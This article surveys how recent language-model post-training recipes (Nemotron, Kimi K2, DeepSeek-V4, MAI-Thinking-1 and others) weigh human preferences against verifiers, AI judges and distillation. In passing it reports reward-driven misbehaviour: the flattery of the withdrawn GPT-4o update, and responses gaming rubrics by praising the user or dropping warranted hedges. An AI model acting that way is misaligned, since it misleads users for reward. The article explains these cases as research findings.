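A recipe can also use the sources one after another. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an open Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters, of which it uses 12 billion for each token. Nvidia trained it in three main stages:

1. RLVR on 21 kinds of task at once, including math, code, safety and chat.
2. Software engineering, with a reward of 1 if the finished code passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Nvidia kept this separate because the rollouts take so much longer.
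3. RLHF, to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with people.

Nvidia used the preference-trained reward model in the last stage and also throughout the first, alongside verifiers. It built this generative reward model much as it had built the one for Nemotron 3 Nano, using some newly collected human preferences. The new version also follows written principles, as in *RLBFF*, so Nvidia can steer the policy's responses about safety and its own identity.

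Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, chose a different order for another Nvidia model. It has the same base model as Nemotron 3 Nano and goes through seven stages, with RLHF in fourth place:

instruction following → several verifiable tasks together → distillation → RLHF → long documents → competitive programming → software engineering

They put instruction following first because training on checkable constraints lowered scores on open-ended chat, which the later RLHF stage could restore with a negligible effect on instruction following.

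Yang and colleagues report that RLHF did not erode the reasoning skills their model had gained from verifiers. They found that some of the RLVR training itself could hurt mathematical reasoning, because it shortened the policy's reasoning and made its outputs less varied. The main conflict they saw was between RLHF and instruction following. When they ran RLHF both with and without written reasoning before the answer, instruction following fell so far that they could not fully recover the earlier gains, so they ran it only with reasoning.

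They also kept the RLHF stage short, at about 30 steps, compared with about 180 for instruction following. They report a KL penalty above zero only for RLHF, where they used it to protect the model's other abilities. So their finding that RLHF didn't damage reasoning comes from a short run with a KL penalty, and may not hold for a longer one.

Each step also took a lot of compute, because Yang and colleagues compared every pair of rollouts instead of using Nemotron 3 Nano's circular comparisons. A step with 128 prompts required 15,360 judgments.

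The two Nvidia teams disagree about how to avoid forgetting. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that training on one kind of task at a time made the model much worse at others. Yang and colleagues found that training one area at a time rarely damaged earlier skills if they ordered the stages well, though scores still drifted as they added more kinds of task. They used distillation to counter the drift, and it is now central to several recipes.

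### Specialists and distillation

In this approach, a developer trains several copies of a model as specialists, called teachers, each with rewards that suit its field, and then trains a single student to imitate them. The teachers' rewards don't need a common scale, because the developer doesn't use them to train the student.

The usual method is on-policy distillation. The student writes a response, and the teacher for that field calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The training signal for a token is:

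log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

Suppose the student begins a reply with "Unfortunately", a word to which it assigned a probability of 40% and the teacher assigned 10%. The signal is log(0.1/0.4), about −1.39, so the word becomes less likely. If the teacher's probability had been 80%, the signal would have been +0.69. Su and colleagues used the same idea to merge specialist judges into one reward model.

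A reward model gives one score for a whole response, whereas a teacher gives separate feedback on every token. Yang and colleagues compared the two on Arena-Hard v2:

| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation reached the same level in creative writing in a third of the steps. But one of the three teachers had gone through RLHF, and the 52 steps don't include training it. The table shows that a student can quickly copy what a preference-trained teacher has learned, but it doesn't show that distillation can do without human preferences. Distillation could still save a lot of work if developers use the same teacher more than once.

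After all seven stages, the model scored 88.2 on hard prompts and 78.7 on creative writing, while Nemotron 3 Nano scored 72.1 and 63.2. The model evidently kept most of its improvement in chat through the long-document and coding stages that followed RLHF.

Nvidia made distillation a main part of its pipeline with *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), after relying on successive stages of reinforcement learning for the earlier Super model. It did so again for Nemotron 3.5 Super, whose report appeared in October 2026. After the stage with routed rewards, Nvidia trained separate teachers for agent tasks, reasoning, several kinds of image and video work, and "alignment", by which it means good conversation that matches human preferences.

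The alignment teacher learned mainly through RLHF. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, Nvidia trained a new generative reward model with a penalty for long reasoning, so that it would judge faster, and added newly collected preference data to the teacher's training mix. The reward model compares each rollout with one fixed response, written by Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, then scores each criterion in a rubric separately and averages the scores. This takes no more comparisons than comparing neighbors in a circle did, and a rollout's reward no longer depends on which neighbors it has. But the comparison may become less informative if the policy starts to beat the fixed response nearly every time.

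Human preferences then reach the final model indirectly, through this teacher. It supplied the feedback for about 15,000 of 56,000 distillation prompts. Its share was 20% in the first stage and 30% in the second, which Nvidia designed partly to improve chat. For a small share of prompts, the teacher was instead a frozen copy of the student's starting checkpoint, which discouraged the student from losing skills that no specialist covered.

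In the second stage, Nvidia also softened the feedback by mixing 20% of the teacher's probabilities with 80% of the student's own. Without this mixing, a token that the teacher would almost never write gets a very large negative signal. With it, the signal can't fall below log 0.8 (about −0.22).

The results depend heavily on the judge. Nvidia's internal chat benchmark uses Gemini 3.1 Pro as its judge, while Arena ratings come from people's votes.

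| Test | Nemotron 3.5 Super | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chat benchmark, win rate | 52.7% | 34.3% |
| Arena rating, no adjustment | 1413 ± 12 | 1445 ± 7 |
| Arena rating, adjusted for style | 1420 ± 12 | 1426 ± 7 |
| Arena rating, adjusted for factuality | 1441 ± 20 | 1386 ± 12 |

The AI judge rates the newer model far above Ultra. Human voters on Arena put it slightly behind before any adjustment, about level after a correction for style, and ahead only after an adjustment for factuality. Matching Ultra is still a good result for a model with less than a quarter of its parameters, and Nvidia calls the new model's Arena ratings preliminary. But a developer who looked only at the AI judge's ratings would have expected people to notice a much bigger improvement.

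Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a smaller model in the same report, was not distilled from specialist models. Nvidia's overview lists only supervised fine-tuning and RLVR for the model's post-training.

### Policies that judge themselves

Training a separate reward model takes time, and a fixed reward model falls behind as the policy changes. A capable policy can judge its own responses instead, as in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025). The policy writes several responses to a request, then acts as a critic and compares them in pairs using rubrics. Some rubrics state general values such as clarity. Others target known tricks, such as opening with praise for the user or explaining why the response is good.

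Moonshot first trained the critic on public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic with results from tasks that a verifier can check. The idea is that a critic that gets better at recognizing correct solutions will also get better at judging less clear-cut responses. That seems likely for an essay with a logical gap, but less likely for a joke or a condolence letter, because the verifier's results contain no information about what makes one joke or letter better than another.

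The *Kimi K2* report acknowledges that its rubrics may favor confident answers even when a question is ambiguous. The rubrics discourage hedging, so a policy could get a higher reward by leaving out "probably" even where the word is warranted.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a successor to *Kimi K2*, still uses verifiers where possible and generative reward models for general tasks. Moonshot gives the reward models several alternative rubrics so that the policy can't adapt to a single one.

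*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) takes self-judgment further. Its larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek prepares training data with rubrics and has the policy act as its own generative reward model, in place of the scalar reward models it used before. Reinforcement learning improves the policy's judgments as well as its answers.

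For the refund request, one network might write eight replies, then act as the judge, redoing the calculation and scoring each reply against a rubric. If its arithmetic has improved since the last round, it should also be better at spotting a missing fee. A separate reward model trained months earlier would not improve in this way.

The risk is that the policy and the judge have the same blind spots. A network that has never learned that customers dislike a certain phrase will keep using it and giving it full marks. The correction has to come from outside the network, and in DeepSeek's recipe it comes partly from "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". DeepSeek doesn't say how many annotations there are, or whether annotators chose between responses, scored them or corrected the judgments. It claims robust scoring and better performance, but its description of the method includes no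 comparison with a scalar reward model trained on more human data.

DeepSeek trained more than ten teachers in this way, in fields such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. It then merged them through on-policy distillation, which replaced the stage in which its previous model had learned from mixed rewards. DeepSeek compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, whereas Nvidia compares them only for the token the student wrote. DeepSeek's method takes more memory but gives a steadier signal.

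### Human preferences as reward and as a test

Microsoft AI trained three specialist models, one for science and math, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, then combined their abilities in one model. For the helpfulness and safety specialist, *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a reward model trained only on human preferences, collected from annotators at several vendors. AI judges and verifiers supply further rewards.

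The reward model reads a request and several responses together, then writes a score from 1 to 5 for each response. Reading the alternatives helps it score consistently, but later scores are noisier because they depend on the earlier ones. Microsoft AI therefore runs the model once for each response, putting a different response first each time and using only the first score. For responses A, B and C, the orders are ABC, BCA and CAB. Each response's reward is the probability that its score is 5 when it comes first.

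A reply with a 50% chance of scoring a 5 therefore earns the same reward whether the other 50% falls on a 4 or a 1. This trains the policy to produce excellent responses, but not specifically to avoid terrible ones. Microsoft AI found this version more stable in training than the alternatives it tried, and uses separate gates for safety.

Developers use AI judges, which usually follow rubrics, mainly because they can adjust them faster than a reward model. But the rubrics tended to make responses longer and more heavily formatted. To counter this, Microsoft AI used the human-trained reward model and a program that penalizes responses outside the normal length range for each prompt. The range also has a lower limit, so the policy can't earn the reward just by writing very short responses.

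Annotators also check the reward model by rating rollouts from training. Their ratings can reveal its errors on the kinds of response the policy has started to write, which a test on held-out preference data alone would not show. Microsoft AI then has people compare the finished model's responses side by side with those of other models. These evaluations can reveal mistakes that the reward model did not detect, but not tastes that all the annotators share.

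### What closed laboratories have disclosed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published much less about how they train their models. OpenAI's post about the withdrawn GPT-4o update is still one of the more informative documents. It describes reinforcement learning with several reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. The weights given to these signals shape the model's final behavior, and by OpenAI's account the update's flattery came partly from how it combined them.

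In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025), Anthropic lists human feedback, Constitutional AI and training for selected character traits among its methods. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) still lists reward modeling as a stage of post-training and describes a focus on verifiable rewards and generative reward models.

All three companies described a mixture of sources for their 2025 models. None of these documents gives the number of human comparisons, the weight of each reward or the share of training that used it. They also don't make clear whether people or language models supplied most of the preferences. The companies had no reason to share these details with competitors, and newer models may well use different recipes.

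### Whether human preferences are losing their place

The recipes give human preferences quite different jobs:

| Recipe | How it combines rewards | What human preferences supply |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Rules for reasoning, reward models for general prompts | No direct part in the helpfulness reward, since DeepSeek-V3 labelled the pairs |
| *Kimi K2* | Verifiers, and the policy as critic | Probably some of the critic's initial training data |
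| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Verifiers and reward model together, then RLHF | Reward |
| Yang and colleagues | Successive stages with distillation | Reward, for about 30 steps and for one teacher |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Routing, then specialists and distillation (Super only) | Reward for the alignment teacher, and evaluation through Arena |
| *MAI-Thinking-1* | Gates and priorities, with three specialists | Reward, checks on the reward model, and evaluation |
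| *DeepSeek-V4* | Specialists and distillation | A small amount of training data for the judge |

The claim that preference-trained reward models are being replaced is strongest for scalar models. DeepSeek has dropped them, and Nvidia's reward models write out a judgment. But Amazon trained Rufus-Air against a scalar model in 2026, and a scalar model takes much less compute to run.

Nvidia and Microsoft AI still collect human preferences and use them as a reward, and Nvidia added new ones for a model it released in October 2026. The companies would have little reason to pay for this if they thought AI judges were good enough. JetBrains left out RLHF for Mellum 2, but that is a coding model, and a program could check its answers to the training prompts.

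The share of training that relies on human preferences has clearly shrunk. In InstructGPT, a reward model trained on human rankings scored every rollout. In newer recipes, human preferences often shape only one short stage or one specialist among several, while verifiers and AI judges score the rest.

Human preferences also have a hidden influence through AI judges. A judge has usually been through post-training itself, often with human preferences, and it passes on some of what it learned. A team that uses Gemma or Qwen as a judge may collect no human preferences and still depend on those that Google or Alibaba collected.

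None of these reports describes training the same policy twice, once with a large set of fresh human preferences and once with rubrics and a self-judging model, and then having people compare the results. DeepSeek, a leading developer, considers a small set of annotations sufficient, but without that comparison it's unclear how much better its model's writing or conversation would have been with more.
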